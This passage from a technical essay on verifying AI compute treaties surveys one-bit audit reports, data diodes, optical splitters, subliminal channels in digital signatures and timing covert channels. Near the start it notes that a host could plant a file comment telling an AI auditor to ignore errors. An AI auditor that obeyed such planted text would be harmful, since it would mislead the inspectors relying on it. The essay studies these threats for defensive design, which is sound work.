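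Rowstron also checked the audit's answers with Gemini CLI, a programming tool that had full access to the code. The tool's findings matched every answer about the papers but contradicted 11 of the others. In one case, the audit had found the code complete, but the tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. The auditor and the tool both used Google's Gemini models, so the comparison may have missed errors they shared.

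Rowstron acknowledges several weaknesses. His test computer had no trusted execution environment, so he only emulated one. The auditor relied on a remote Gemini model, so the code that was meant to stay secret went to the model's provider. A smaller model could run inside the protected area, but he expects it to give worse answers. The time the auditor takes to answer can also leak information. He proposes making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. At that rate, 40 questions would take over 13 hours.

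The host can also cheat by hiding instructions in its files, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron sees no way to prevent this, since the auditor has to read the files. He relies on the signed record, which would preserve the hidden text as evidence for a court. That may deter a company, but rival states have no court that both would obey. In this case, the host also holds the only key to the detailed log.

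He mentions that the host could approve each question before the auditor answers it. This would be essential between rivals. But the inspector would learn something even from a refusal, so the host would have to count it as another possible answer.

### Lucid Computing's claim

The start-up Lucid Computing says it can already produce yes-or-no reports. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, the company is building software that runs in trusted execution environments on AI chips, checks whether a particular model is running or whether the chip is training, and sends out a yes or no. Its chief executive, Kristian Rönn, says the design protects industrial secrets and users' privacy.

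This is the company's own claim, and its other products reveal more than one bit. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes an "AI Passport", a receipt for each use of a model that contains the model's identity, the results of the policy checks and a certificate from the machine. The model's identity alone takes almost seven bits if there are a hundred approved models.

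Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot in which testers at a government-funded institute will attack Lucid's system there, on two servers with eight H100 chips each. A device inside the cluster will compare its measurements with a signed description of the job, apply the agreed policy and issue a receipt. The testers will choose their attacks without showing Lucid the plan, under an agreement to publish failures as well as successes. Lucid acknowledges that it will measure and limit side channels but not eliminate them, that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack".

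### Assurance against exposure

Daley doubts that better technology will let rival states assure inspectors without exposing secrets. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He argues that any additional measure that assures the inspector may expose something that has strategic value for the host. Limiting that exposure leaves the inspector in doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more assurance.

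He expects AI to make this worse, because the same analysis that detects forbidden runs also extracts secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of compliance reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite pictures and data on power use and hiring, the reports may reveal when the next model is due.

The argument builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who hold that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance can also reveal vulnerabilities. Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring channel should separate the compliance claim from everything else, and that the host should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

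A one-bit module is about as strict a filter as anyone could design, and it weakens the argument that more assurance requires more disclosure. Suppose the module checks one rule at first and later checks twenty, sending "pass" only if the host has kept them all. The inspector now has assurance about nineteen more rules, but the output is still one bit. Counting operations exactly instead of estimating them also adds no output. But if the module has a covert channel, checking twenty rules leaves the host worse off than checking one, because more of its secrets could leak.

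Daley's point about doubt is harder to answer, because an inspector who receives a bare "no" can't tell which of the twenty rules the host has broken, by how much, or whether the module is faulty. Suppose one reporting period in a thousand contains a violation, the module catches 95 per cent of violations, and one honest period in a hundred sets off a false alarm. Out of 100,000 periods, 95 end in a justified "no" and 999 in a false one. A single "no" therefore means a violation only about 9 per cent of the time, so a government could hardly abandon a treaty over one, though it couldn't ignore it either.

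It can consult a second module of a different design. If the two modules make unrelated errors, a "no" from both means a violation about 90 per cent of the time, and the host discloses only one more bit. But an unusual but permitted job might cause both modules to answer "no" wrongly, in which case the second answer adds little.

The inspector can also ask the host to explain an alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a host could respond to a false alarm without revealing its real work by presenting a small, harmless job that sets off the same alarm. This would prove that the alarm can be wrong, but not that it was wrong this time.

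If the doubt remains, people have to inspect in person. In Daley's example, a joint secretariat would request managed access, a visit under agreed restrictions. The host then has to show much of what the one-bit output was designed to hide, so the module only limits that exposure to days when the answer is "no". How often this happens depends partly on how much doubt a government will accept. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) concludes from nuclear arms control that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. An inspector that demands a visit after every unexplained "no" will mostly investigate false alarms.

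A malicious inspector might want those visits so that it can see inside the data centre. If it has tampered with the module, it can trigger one at any time by making the module send a false "no". The leakage budget doesn't prevent this, because "no" is a permitted report and carries only one bit. The host needs a way to show that the answer was wrong. It also needs an agreement, made before the first "no" arrives, on how many visits a "no" can lead to and what the visitors may see.

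## One-way links: data diodes, splitters and retransmission

Limiting what the module may report achieves little if the cable that brings in the inspector's questions can also carry data out. A data diode is a link built so that signals can physically travel in only one direction, so the host does not have to trust software to keep the cable one-way.

Fibre-optic equipment normally uses two fibres, one for each direction. A transceiver at each end has a light source for sending and a light sensor for receiving. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, describes a diode for Australia's defence department that leaves out one of the fibres. The receiving computer still has a light source, but no fibre leads from it back to the sender. The sending transceiver would not work without incoming light, so the design includes a third transceiver solely to supply it. All the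 parts are ordinary commercial products. Stevens warns against devices that send and receive through a single fibre, since they have no return fibre to leave out.

Cankaya goes further and removes the unused half of each transceiver, leaving the sender without a sensor and the receiver without a laser, and places an optical isolator between them. In the simplest kind of isolator, a filter admits light that vibrates in one plane, a magnetised crystal turns that plane by 45 degrees, and a second filter at the matching angle lets the light out. The crystal turns returning light another 45 degrees in the same direction, so it reaches the first filter at a right angle and is blocked. The crystal gives exactly 45 degrees at only one wavelength, so a spy might try another. Cankaya therefore has the host monitor the fibre on both sides of the diode for light travelling the wrong way, since there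 should never be any.

Arms control helped to produce this technology. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* reports that Curt Nilsen was working on ways to monitor materials under arms agreements when he needed to send unclassified data to both classified and unclassified computers. His link had a light-emitting diode at one end and a light detector at the other. Companies now sell data diodes as finished boxes. BAE Systems offers one that runs at up to 10 gigabits a second. Electronics inside that box keep the signal one-way, so a buyer can't confirm the direction by looking for a missing fibre.

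### Direction and content

A data diode stops leaks when the secret network is at the receiving end, as in its usual military role, because data can come in from less secret networks but nothing can go back. A verification module's reports travel the other way, from the place where the secrets are to a rival state. A diode on that outgoing line does not restrict what the reports contain. A two-terabyte model could pass through a 10-gigabit diode in about 27 minutes, and a 256-bit key in 26 billionths of a second.

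A diode on the incoming line does help the host, because it forces all output onto the outgoing line, where the host counts the bits. In Cankaya's design, the inspector uses the incoming line to tell the evaluation room which records to check. This room is a set of isolated computers on the host's site that examine sampled evidence. The diode lets the inspector's challenges in and lets nothing out by the same path. The room as a whole still has a two-way connection to the inspector, because its answers leave on the outgoing line.

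A diode on the outgoing line also protects the host by preventing anyone outside from using that line to control the module. Stevens describes this as a second use of diodes, to protect the sending system. Jones and Bowersox, in *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, apply it to elections, where the computer that counts the votes has to publish results but nobody on the internet should be able to reach it. They argue that even one incoming bit is too many, because it could signal to corrupted software that it can cheat unobserved.

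Cutting off incoming signals also helps the host by making spying less efficient. An inspector can search for a secret number by repeatedly halving the range because they see each answer before choosing the next question. A tampered module that receives no instructions has to follow a plan made before installation, when its makers knew less about the data centre.

But an outgoing diode doesn't block every instruction. A network tap reads customers' requests, so an agent of the inspector could send it a prearranged phrase as a customer. The evaluation room receives challenges, and an inspector who can choose any one of a million records can encode about 20 bits in the choice. The two sides could prevent this by choosing records with a joint random draw, but the inspector could not then go straight to a record that looked suspicious.

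### Doing without acknowledgements

Most computer networks depend on the receiver to confirm each piece of data and the sender to resend whatever got lost. A data diode blocks these confirmations, so the sender never learns whether anything arrived.

Stevens used a protocol that needs no replies. Each transmission begins with a short notice giving its serial number, length and destination, and ends with a notice that it is complete. A program on the receiving side looks for gaps in the serial numbers and lists what is missing, and a person then has the sender repeat it. The sender also pauses between packets, since an overloaded receiver can't signal it to slow down. Stevens found the protocol very reliable in practice, though it doesn't guarantee delivery.

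A verification module can't use the last part of this scheme so easily, because a request to repeat a report is itself an incoming message. Sending every report several times from the start would be simpler. If one transmission in a thousand is lost and the losses are independent, sending each report three times reduces the chance of losing it to one in a billion. Jones and Bowersox propose broadcasting election results in a continuous loop, so that a receiver who misses a line gets it on a later round.

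They also rely on forward error correction, which adds extra bits so the receiver can repair damage. In the simplest version, the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority. If one bit in a thousand arrives wrong, this lowers the error rate to about three in a million. Neither retransmission nor error correction has to increase the leak, because the report determines the repeats and the extra bits. But the host has to check that they match the report, or a module could hide other data in deliberate "errors" in the second copy.

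The lack of replies on the incoming line hardly matters. In Cankaya's design, the evaluation room normally answers a challenge by sending back the challenged hashes. The inspector already knows these hashes, so learns only that the challenge arrived and the records passed.

### The NRL Pump

Engineers tried to make replies safer before they settled for having none. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) consider a low-security computer that sends messages to a high-security one. The link is unreliable without acknowledgements, but spyware on the high-security computer can use them to send information back by choosing when to acknowledge each message.

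Suppose the spyware can delay each acknowledgement by either one or two milliseconds. A series of delays that fills *k* milliseconds ends with a delay of one or two milliseconds, so the number of possible series is the number for *k* − 1 plus the number for *k* − 2. This is the Fibonacci rule, so the number of series grows by a factor of about 1.618 with each added millisecond. The base-2 logarithm of 1.618 is about 0.69, so the spyware can send about 0.69 bits per millisecond, enough to leak a 256-bit key in less than 0.4 seconds.

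Kang and Moskowitz, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, put a device they called the Pump between the low-security computer and the secret one. The Pump stores each message from the low-security computer in a buffer and acknowledges it immediately, then passes it on and collects the secret computer's acknowledgement separately. As long as the buffer has space, the acknowledgements the low-security computer receives don't depend on what the secret computer does.

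Spyware can get around this by not accepting messages until the buffer is full. It then controls how long each new message waits for a space. The Pump therefore adds random delays to its acknowledgements, which makes the spyware's timing harder to read. According to Kang and Moskowitz, these delays barely slow traffic when there is no spyware, but they reduce the leak without eliminating it.

The laboratory went on to build the Pump (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, *The Pump*). *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) calls it a standard way of dealing with such leaks. Jones and Bowersox rejected it for elections because of its return channel, and because a device with several processors and its own memory is hard for an outsider to check.

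Both objections apply between rival states. A Pump would go on the host's incoming line, where its acknowledgements would give the module a second way to send data out. Both sides would also have to trust one more computer. The Pump was worth this trouble for military networks with many messages to deliver, but an inspector who sends a few short challenges a day can repeat them instead.

### One report leaves the site

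Since a diode can't control what a report contains, the host also needs to see the report and remove anything that isn't part of it. Cankaya's 2026 design does this with optical splitters and equipment that the host owns.

Suppose the inspector's network tap has just computed a hash of some traffic. Its laser sends the hash into a fibre. The tap adds no timestamp, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a message that nobody could check. Instead, both sides note the time when the hash reaches them.

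The fibre first passes through an optical splitter, a passive glass device that copies the light into two fibres. One fibre goes to the host, which receives all the bits the tap sends and can compare them with its own calculation. The other goes to a gateway that the host owns.

The copy may not reveal everything in the light, because a sensor that registers only brightness would miss a second message in the light's exact colour or polarisation. The gateway removes such messages by converting the light to an electrical signal, reading the ones and zeros, and resending them with the host's own laser, so no light from the inspector's equipment leaves the site.

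The gateway also holds the hashes and releases them in batches or at random times, so the tap can't leak information by sending a report a millisecond early. For the similar task of cleaning a data centre's ordinary traffic, Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* suggests holding packets for about 10 milliseconds, but a daily verdict could be held for hours.

Holding the report also gives the host time to finish its comparison and to block the report if it finds an unexpected bit.

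The inspector's report now passes through the host's gateway, so the host could alter it. A second splitter after the gateway sends a copy of the outgoing light back to the inspector's device, which checks that the gateway has forwarded exactly what it received. Cankaya and colleagues use the same arrangement in their tap.

Detecting a change is only useful if the device can report it to the inspector, and the device can only send messages through the host's gateway. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open problem. With digital signatures, the inspector outside could recognise an altered report without an alarm. The host could still block the report, but the inspector would notice that an expected message was missing. However, signatures create a new risk for the host, because a single message can have many valid signatures and the choice among them can carry information.

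Splitters can also carry light from an outgoing fibre back towards the sender, so the host might interfere with the tap by feeding light into its listening fibre. Isolators on the listening fibres prevent this, and Cankaya and colleagues rely on them to ensure that each side can observe without interfering.

Nobody has yet shown that the whole arrangement works in hardware, and no hostile team has attacked it. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their tap in software at about 39 megabits a second and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. That estimate is believable because splitters, isolators and fast network taps are already on sale.

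### Inspecting glass instead of chips

The design lets each side monitor the other, so neither has to trust the other's processors. Each side relies on its own device, the host's gateway or the inspector's tap, and treats the other's as hostile. Under Cankaya's rules, each side continues to distrust any chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it.

Both sides have to trust the splitters, the diodes and the enclosures around the equipment, because these control where the light goes. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused so closely that light leaks from one core into the other. Another kind guides light along paths etched into a small piece of glass. Cankaya points out that neither contains transistors or software, and that glass is transparent.

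To check such a part, an inspector only has to confirm with a microscope that it contains nothing but glass. A chip is meant to contain billions of transistors, so the inspector would have to confirm that all of them do what the maker claims. Cankaya mentions a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities in its silicon. The layout stayed the same, and the change was hard to see even with an electron microscope.

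An isolator is a little harder to check than a splitter because it also contains a crystal and a magnet. A thorough examination may destroy a part, so Cankaya wants the optical parts to be easy to swap while the system is running. Either side could then pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory. Random sampling is enough for the parts, but the cables of the inspector's devices need continuous monitoring, as does everyone who enters the building and touches the equipment.

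Jones and Bowersox are more sceptical of fibre optics, which they rejected for elections because it is hard to see which way the data travel without taking the equipment apart. Their own diode uses two red lights and fewer than 20 simple components, and it fits into a mint tin. It can work through a window, with the sender in the counting room and the receiver among the observers. An observer can easily see that a fibre is missing from Stevens's device, but still has to trust that a port labelled "receive" has no laser behind it. States can open the device to check, though election observers usually can't.

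The mint-tin diode worked reliably at 9,600 bits a second, which is too slow for a modern network but more than enough to send a daily verdict. The low speed also helps the host, since sending out a two-terabyte model would take over 50 years.

Passive splitting requires fibre because copper cables can't be split passively, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. With copper, a device has to read the electrical signal and send it again, so one side again has to trust a chip. Splitting also weakens the light, since each copy gets only part of it. It is still uncertain whether the fastest cables inside a data centre can lose that much light and still work, but the two sides can design a report line from the start with enough light for both.

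### What still gets through

A gateway that repeats every permitted bit also repeats any message hidden in those bits. If a report has two valid forms, the module can encode a secret in which form it sends, and that secret passes unchanged through the splitter, the electrical conversion and the second laser. The host can use its copy to detect this only if it can work out exactly what the report should have been.

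Good parts can also fail if they are connected wrongly. Stevens's diode is one-way only because no fibre runs from the receiving computer back to the sender. A technician could make the link two-way by unplugging the third transceiver from the sender and connecting the receiving computer's idle light source in its place. A spare fibre that bypasses the gateway would carry the inspector's light out of the building, along with any signals hidden in it. A misplaced part can hurt the inspector too. If the second splitter is before the gateway instead of after it, the inspector's device compares its report with a copy the gateway hasn't touched, and approves it whatever the host sends out afterwards.

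In any of these cases, a laboratory that examined the parts would find nothing wrong. The two sides would have to trace every fibre from end to end when they install the system, and then make sure nobody moves one. Cankaya assumes a correct installation and leaves the procedure for ensuring it to later work.

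## Hidden messages inside permitted outputs

The gateway can remove everything from a report except its ones and zeros, but if more than one sequence of bits is allowed, the module can send a hidden message through which one it uses. Suppose a report has ten labelled fields and the agreement does not fix their order. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, so the order alone can carry almost 22 bits, even though the inspector gets the same facts from each. The choice between writing 3 and 3.0 can carry another bit.

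A fixed report format removes choices that the module could use to hide a message. The agreement can set the exact wording of "pass" and "fail" and allow nothing else, not even a timestamp. But each report also needs something new in it, to stop the host from sending Monday's "pass" again on Tuesday. A running number works as well as a random one for this, and because the host can predict it, the host can check that no message is hidden in it.

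Authentication is harder to fix. The module usually proves that a report is its own by attaching to the verdict a long number that the host must be unable to produce. The host therefore has to let out a number it could not have calculated itself. If the module can choose among several valid numbers, its choice can carry a hidden message inside a valid cryptographic one, which is called a subliminal channel.

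### A hundred missiles and a thousand silos

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered subliminal channels while working on arms control. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a system to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would have needed signed messages that they could verify and the Americans could not forge.

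In ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Klaus Schmeh retells Simmons's account and gives more of the design. Trucks would keep moving 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying a dummy load instead. Each silo would have a sealed unit containing a sensor, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When the Soviets sent a query, the unit would return "missile" or "no missile" with a checksum. Only the Americans would know which unit was in which silo. More than 100 "missile" responses would mean that the United States had broken the agreement.

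The other experts had already approved the design when it reached Sandia. Simmons noticed that the Soviets, who would build the cryptographic part, could make the checksum carry extra information. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos. Even one hidden bit per answer would be enough if the units stayed in place. After ten answers the Soviets would know where a unit was, and each later answer of "missile" from that unit would give them a target. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that such information could have helped a first strike.

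In Schmeh's retelling, the US National Security Agency (NSA) accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

Parts of this history are uncertain. Schmeh connects the system with SALT II, the arms treaty of 1979, but one of his readers objected that SALT II did not reduce Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused them with the MX, a later missile. Schmeh also could not work out exactly how the trick worked, because Simmons wrote his account about twenty years later from old notes he no longer understood. Simmons's papers from the 1980s explain the principle much more clearly.

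### Two ciphers for one message

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) begins with equipment for monitoring a nuclear test ban. Simmons already calls the party that checks the outgoing messages the "host". The equipment encrypts its messages with a secret key, and the host has a different key that can only decrypt, so the host can read every message before forwarding it but can't forge one.

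To show that a message is authentic, the equipment adds an ending agreed in advance. In Simmons's example, 48 bits of data are followed by 16 zeros. If a forger sends a random 64-bit cipher, it has a one in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

The equipment could send the inspector a hidden message even if the host decrypts each cipher and finds only the expected data and the zeros. It might secretly have two encryption keys that produce different ciphers for the same message, both of which decrypt correctly. It can use one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The inspector knows both keys, so he encrypts the message with each and checks which result matches the cipher he received.

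Because of this hidden bit, the inspector has to accept twice as many ciphers, which doubles a forger's chance of success to one in 32,768. In this kind of system, each hidden bit reduces the inspector's protection against forgery by one bit. Simmons then showed that digital signatures can carry hidden bits without reducing this protection, because they contain more bits than that protection requires.

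### A one-bit verdict and a 256-bit secret

A digital signature is a number that a sender calculates from a message with a secret signing key. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not make one. Many schemes also use a fresh random number for each signature, so a single message has an enormous number of valid signatures.

One scheme that Simmons examined, by Taher ElGamal, produces signatures made of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The sender picks a random number *r* and calculates *x* = *wʳ* (modulo *p*), where *w* and *p* are public. It then chooses *y* so that

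*m* = *ux* + *ry* (modulo *p* − 1),

where *m* is the message and *u* the signing key. An outsider knows *m*, *x* and *y*, but not *u* or *r*, and can't solve one equation for two unknowns. Recovering *r* from *x* alone is also infeasible if *p* is large enough. But somebody who knows *u* has only one unknown left and can calculate *r*. If a module uses a piece of secret data as its "random" number, anyone with the signing key can read that data from a perfectly valid signature.

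Simmons calculated that a third of a signed message in this scheme carries the message itself, a third proves that it is authentic, and a third is free for hidden data. When the message is a one-bit verdict, the hidden data can be far larger than the message. If the random number has 256 bits, a single "pass" can carry a whole encryption key. A host that had planned to release 365 bits a year could leak more than 93,000.

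The receiver in the ElGamal channel has to know the sender's signing key. *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) lists this as a shortcoming because the receiver could then forge the sender's signature. This is no obstacle for an inspector who built the module, because the reports are addressed to him anyway.

Keeping the signing key from the inspector would not close the channel either. As Anderson and colleagues explain, the module can try one random number after another until part of the signature matches the bits being leaked. Ten bits take about a thousand tries, and each further bit doubles the number of tries. A module that had time for a billion tries between reports could hide about 30 bits in each report.

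Specialists disagreed about which signature scheme left the most room for hidden messages. May (1993), in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, reproduces an abstract in which Simmons calls the DSA, then a new American government scheme, "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". Anderson and colleagues replied that the DSA minimises the room for hidden messages. It closes a channel in ElGamal's scheme that lets the sender hide a long message while giving up only part of the signing key. The dispute makes little difference to a host facing an inspector who already has the whole key, because the random number in both schemes can carry hidden data.

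### Why a "deterministic" signature is not enough

The module's makers might offer a deterministic signature instead. The software then uses a fixed rule to calculate *r* from the message and the signing key, so the same message always gets the same signature. A module that follows this rule can't choose *r* to encode hidden information.

But the host can't tell whether the module follows the rule. To find out, the host would have to repeat the calculation, which requires the signing key, and with that key it could forge reports. The public check doesn't help, because it accepts a signature made with any *r*.

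The host could have the module sign the same message twice and compare the signatures. This would expose a module that picks a new number for each signature, but not one that hides the same piece of a stolen key every time it signs a given message. The host can't make this comparison in normal operation, because every report has a new sequence number.

### Signatures that leave no choice

The host is safest with a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. Some versions of RSA, a widely used scheme, have this property, as does the newer BLS scheme. The host checks the signature with the public key, and if it is valid, it is the only valid signature the module could have produced for that message.

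The host also has to check the public key when the module is installed, because several signatures may be valid for one message under a badly formed key. That would recreate Simmons's trick with two ciphers. For the inspector, the main drawback is weaker long-term security, since a host with a large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that RSA and BLS rely on and forge a "pass".

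Another remedy is for both sides to contribute to the random number. In ElGamal's scheme, the module would pick a number *a* and show the host *wᵃ*, which commits the module to *a* without revealing it. The host would then send its own random number *b*, and the module would have to sign with *r* = *a* + *b*. The host can check this without knowing *a*, because *x* must equal *wᵃ* multiplied by *wᵇ*. As long as the inspector doesn't know *b*, the result looks random to him and carries no message.

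This lets the host send data into the module, which the inspector may not like. If the host could make the module use the same *a* twice, perhaps by cutting its power at the right moment, the host would have two equations in two unknowns and could calculate the signing key. The module can also leak data by faking a failure and restarting until *a* + *b* encodes the bits to be leaked. A thousand attempts would be enough to hide about ten bits, so the host has to limit restarts.

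### Releasing the key afterwards

Simmons describes an older remedy for systems in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. After the message arrives, they give the host the key so it can check that the message contained nothing else.

For a daily verdict, the inspector could store a separate key in the module for each day. The module would use that day's key to calculate a checksum of the verdict by a rule that allows only one result. After receiving the report, the inspector would release the key and the host would repeat the calculation. The inspector would have to give the host a hash of each key beforehand. Otherwise, the inspector could search for a key that made a doctored checksum appear correct.

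Simmons objected that the host has to trust the other side until the key arrives. If the checksum contains stolen data, the host finds out only after the data have left. A shorter checksum can leak less, but it also makes forgery harder for the inspector to detect. A 128-bit checksum could leak half of a 256-bit secret key, while a 32-bit checksum could leak only an eighth. A host that tried to forge the 32-bit checksum would still have only a one in 4.3 billion chance of success. Since a failed forgery would expose the host, 32 bits may be enough for the inspector.

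Simmons saw no way to avoid this temporary trust when the key is shared, but a commitment seems to offer one. The host would keep the report and send the inspector only a hash of it, mixed with the host's own random number so that the hash reveals nothing. The inspector would then release the key, and the host would check the checksum before sending the report. The host can't forge the report because it committed to the contents before seeing the key, and the module can't leak anything through the checksum because the host checks it first.

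This requires an exchange of messages every day. A host that dislikes a verdict can also refuse to send the report and blame a breakdown. When the two sides share a key, the inspector could have calculated the checksum himself, so he can't use it to convince other countries that a "fail" really came from the module.

### Sixteen bits in the time of day

A daily report that can arrive at any second of the day has 86,400 possible arrival times, so its timing can carry up to 16.4 bits. At that rate, the timing alone would leak a 256-bit key in 16 days, even if every report were the same correctly signed "pass".

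Shortening the period in which the report may arrive helps little, because the inspector can use a more precise clock. If the module may send its report anytime within an agreed minute, and the inspector measures the time to a thousandth of a second, there are 60,000 possible times, enough to encode 15.9 bits.

The host therefore has to keep the module from controlling when its reports are sent. The gateway that re-sends the reports can hold each one until noon, regardless of when the module finished it. The inspector gets each report up to a day late, which matters little for a daily verdict on a training run that lasts months.

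A random delay would be less effective. If the gateway delays each report by a random time of up to an hour, the inspector can still tell whether the module finished in the morning or the evening. He can also average out the noise if the module repeats a finer signal often enough. Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, note that early proposals to add random noise gave no formal bound on the leak.

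The Deterland system controls timing on cloud computers that several customers share. It holds a program's output until the end of a fixed interval and then releases it all together. Programs inside can't read the real time, only an artificial clock that advances with the number of instructions they have carried out. In some configurations this slows heavy calculations by less than 10 per cent, but the slowdown is greater for programs that constantly respond to users.

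Sending the report only at set intervals limits the leak but may not remove it. If the gateway sends the report at the end of whichever hour the module finishes, there are 24 possible times, which can carry 4.6 bits, and only a single fixed time reduces this to zero.

### Wardens that rewrite messages

The signed verdict usually travels in a network packet, and a module could hide data in the packet itself. For instance, an ordinary internet connection begins with a 32-bit number that the sender picks, and the module could pick one that encodes a secret. It could also hide data in unused parts of the packet's header or in the packet's length.

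An active warden is a device that removes hidden messages by changing the traffic. The name comes from Simmons's first paper on the subject, in which two prisoners exchange messages through a warden who insists on reading them. A passive warden only reads the messages, while an active one also changes them, as American postal censors did in the Second World War. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The new wording kept the meaning but spoiled any code that depended on the old one.

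The host can't reword a signed report, because changing a single bit would invalidate the signature. The format and the signature scheme therefore have to remove every choice from the signed part, and the warden can handle everything around it. The host's gateway can take the verdict and the signature out of the module's packet, discard the rest and build a new packet, so it doesn't need to clean the original.

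NetWarden, a research system from 2020, used programmable network switches to disrupt covert channels in passing traffic without slowing the network much. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter system for companies that process confidential data on rented computers. A separate network device sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, whatever the computer is doing, and fills the gaps with dummy data. Anyone watching the cable sees only a steady stream of random-looking bits.

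In tests, fine-tuning two versions of Llama 3, an open AI model, took 2.1 to 4.1 per cent longer with IOValve. When the smaller version answered prompts in batches, its top speed fell by 1.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues argue that covert channels are much easier to eliminate at the edge of a whole machine than inside a processor, where programs share many parts and timing leaks have remained unsolved for decades. A verification module with one outgoing cable has the same advantage.

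IOValve's encryption would not help the host, because it hides the data from everyone except the intended recipient, who in this case is the suspected spy. Its fixed packet sizes and sending times would still be useful, and they would add almost no overhead for one packet a day. IOValve also requires its users to trust both the device and the physical security of the company that houses it. A host could meet this condition by owning the warden. The inspector would then need a way to confirm that the warden forwards verdicts unchanged, such as the second splitter in Cankaya's design.

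### Failing on chosen days

Even if the host fixes the wording, the signature, the time and the packet, the module can still leak information by choosing whether to produce a valid report. Cryptographers found the same problem in protocols designed to prevent subliminal channels, where the sender could convey a bit by deliberately failing to complete the protocol.

In 2000, the cryptographers Sung-Ming Yen and Marc Joye showed that even an honest device can leak secrets through its errors. An attacker disturbs a calculation at a step that affects the result only if a particular bit of the secret key is one. An error then reveals that the bit is one, and a normal answer reveals that it is zero. The device leaks this bit even if it checks its results and withholds wrong ones.

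A dishonest module can encode information in the days on which it fails. Three faults in a year can leak about 23 bits this way, or more than seven per fault, compared with three bits if each fault carried only one. With no limit on faults, a module could leak a 256-bit key in a year by failing on a little over seventy days chosen to encode it.

The remedy is to cap the number of faults, as in the leakage budget. Once the cap is reached, the automatic reports end and human inspectors are brought in. A lower cap allows less leakage, but ordinary breakdowns will reach it more often. The table assumes that an honest module has either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100 chance of failing each day, independent of other days.

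| Fault that ends the reports | Most that faults can leak in a year | Years in which an honest module reaches it, at 1 failure in 1,000 | The same, at 1 failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.5 bits | 31% | 97% |
| 2nd | 16 bits | 5% | 88% |
| 3rd | 23 bits | 0.6% | 71% |
| 5th | 36 bits | 0.004% | 30% |
| 10th | 63 bits | almost none | 0.4% |

With reliable equipment, a cap of three would rarely cause a needless inspection. Equipment that fails once in a hundred reports would cause one in most years, and the host would have to choose between frequent inspections and a cap high enough to leak a quarter of a key. The two sides therefore need to measure the failure rate before they agree on a cap. Cankaya recommends that they test the system to identify typical false alarms, and agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would reliably establish whether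 the cause was technical error or malice.

The host can also abuse the cap. If only the third fault has consequences, the host can block two reports a year and claim that the module broke down. The inspector loses little if the module keeps a running total of the host's computing, because the next report will cover the missing days. But if each report covers only its own day, the host gets two days a year without inspection.

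Less frequent reports would also reduce the leak. With twelve monthly reports and the same cap of three faults, only 299 patterns of faults are possible, which can carry 8.2 bits a year instead of 23. However, the inspector would learn of violations later.

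## Letting both sides recompute what leaves the module

The host can limit a daily verdict to one bit in a fixed format, but it can't do this with the output of a network tap. For each group of packets it sees, the tap sends the inspector a commitment in the form of a 256-bit hash, which looks like a random number. In the most demanding case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, with 100,000 AI chips and a separate hash for every packet, the inspector would receive about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. That is enough data to hold 100,000 two-terabyte models, so any limit that let the hashes through would be too high to stop a model from leaking.

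The host recomputes each hash and compares it with the splitter's copy. Each group of packets has only one correct hash, so a tampered tap can't hide a message by choosing among valid hashes.

The host has to check every hash, because a single false one can carry a whole 256-bit key. If the host checked only 99 per cent of them, a spy would have a one in a hundred chance of getting the key out on the first try.

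### One request from capture to verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in the data centre. After the host's gateway decrypts it, the tap overwrites the parts of each packet's header where someone could hide a message, such as the port number. It uses random numbers that neither side can choose, because each side's device commits to a number before both reveal theirs and the tap combines them. The tap then hashes the packets' contents in groups of an agreed size. The model's answer goes out through the same tap.

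Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet holds one token. If the first customer's answer has 120 tokens and the second customer's has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The host stores the text and records which text belongs to which hash. A year of traffic from 100,000 chips would need at most 1,260 petabytes. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The archive is also a new risk, and Baker and colleagues list the storage of users' data among the confidentiality problems of verification.

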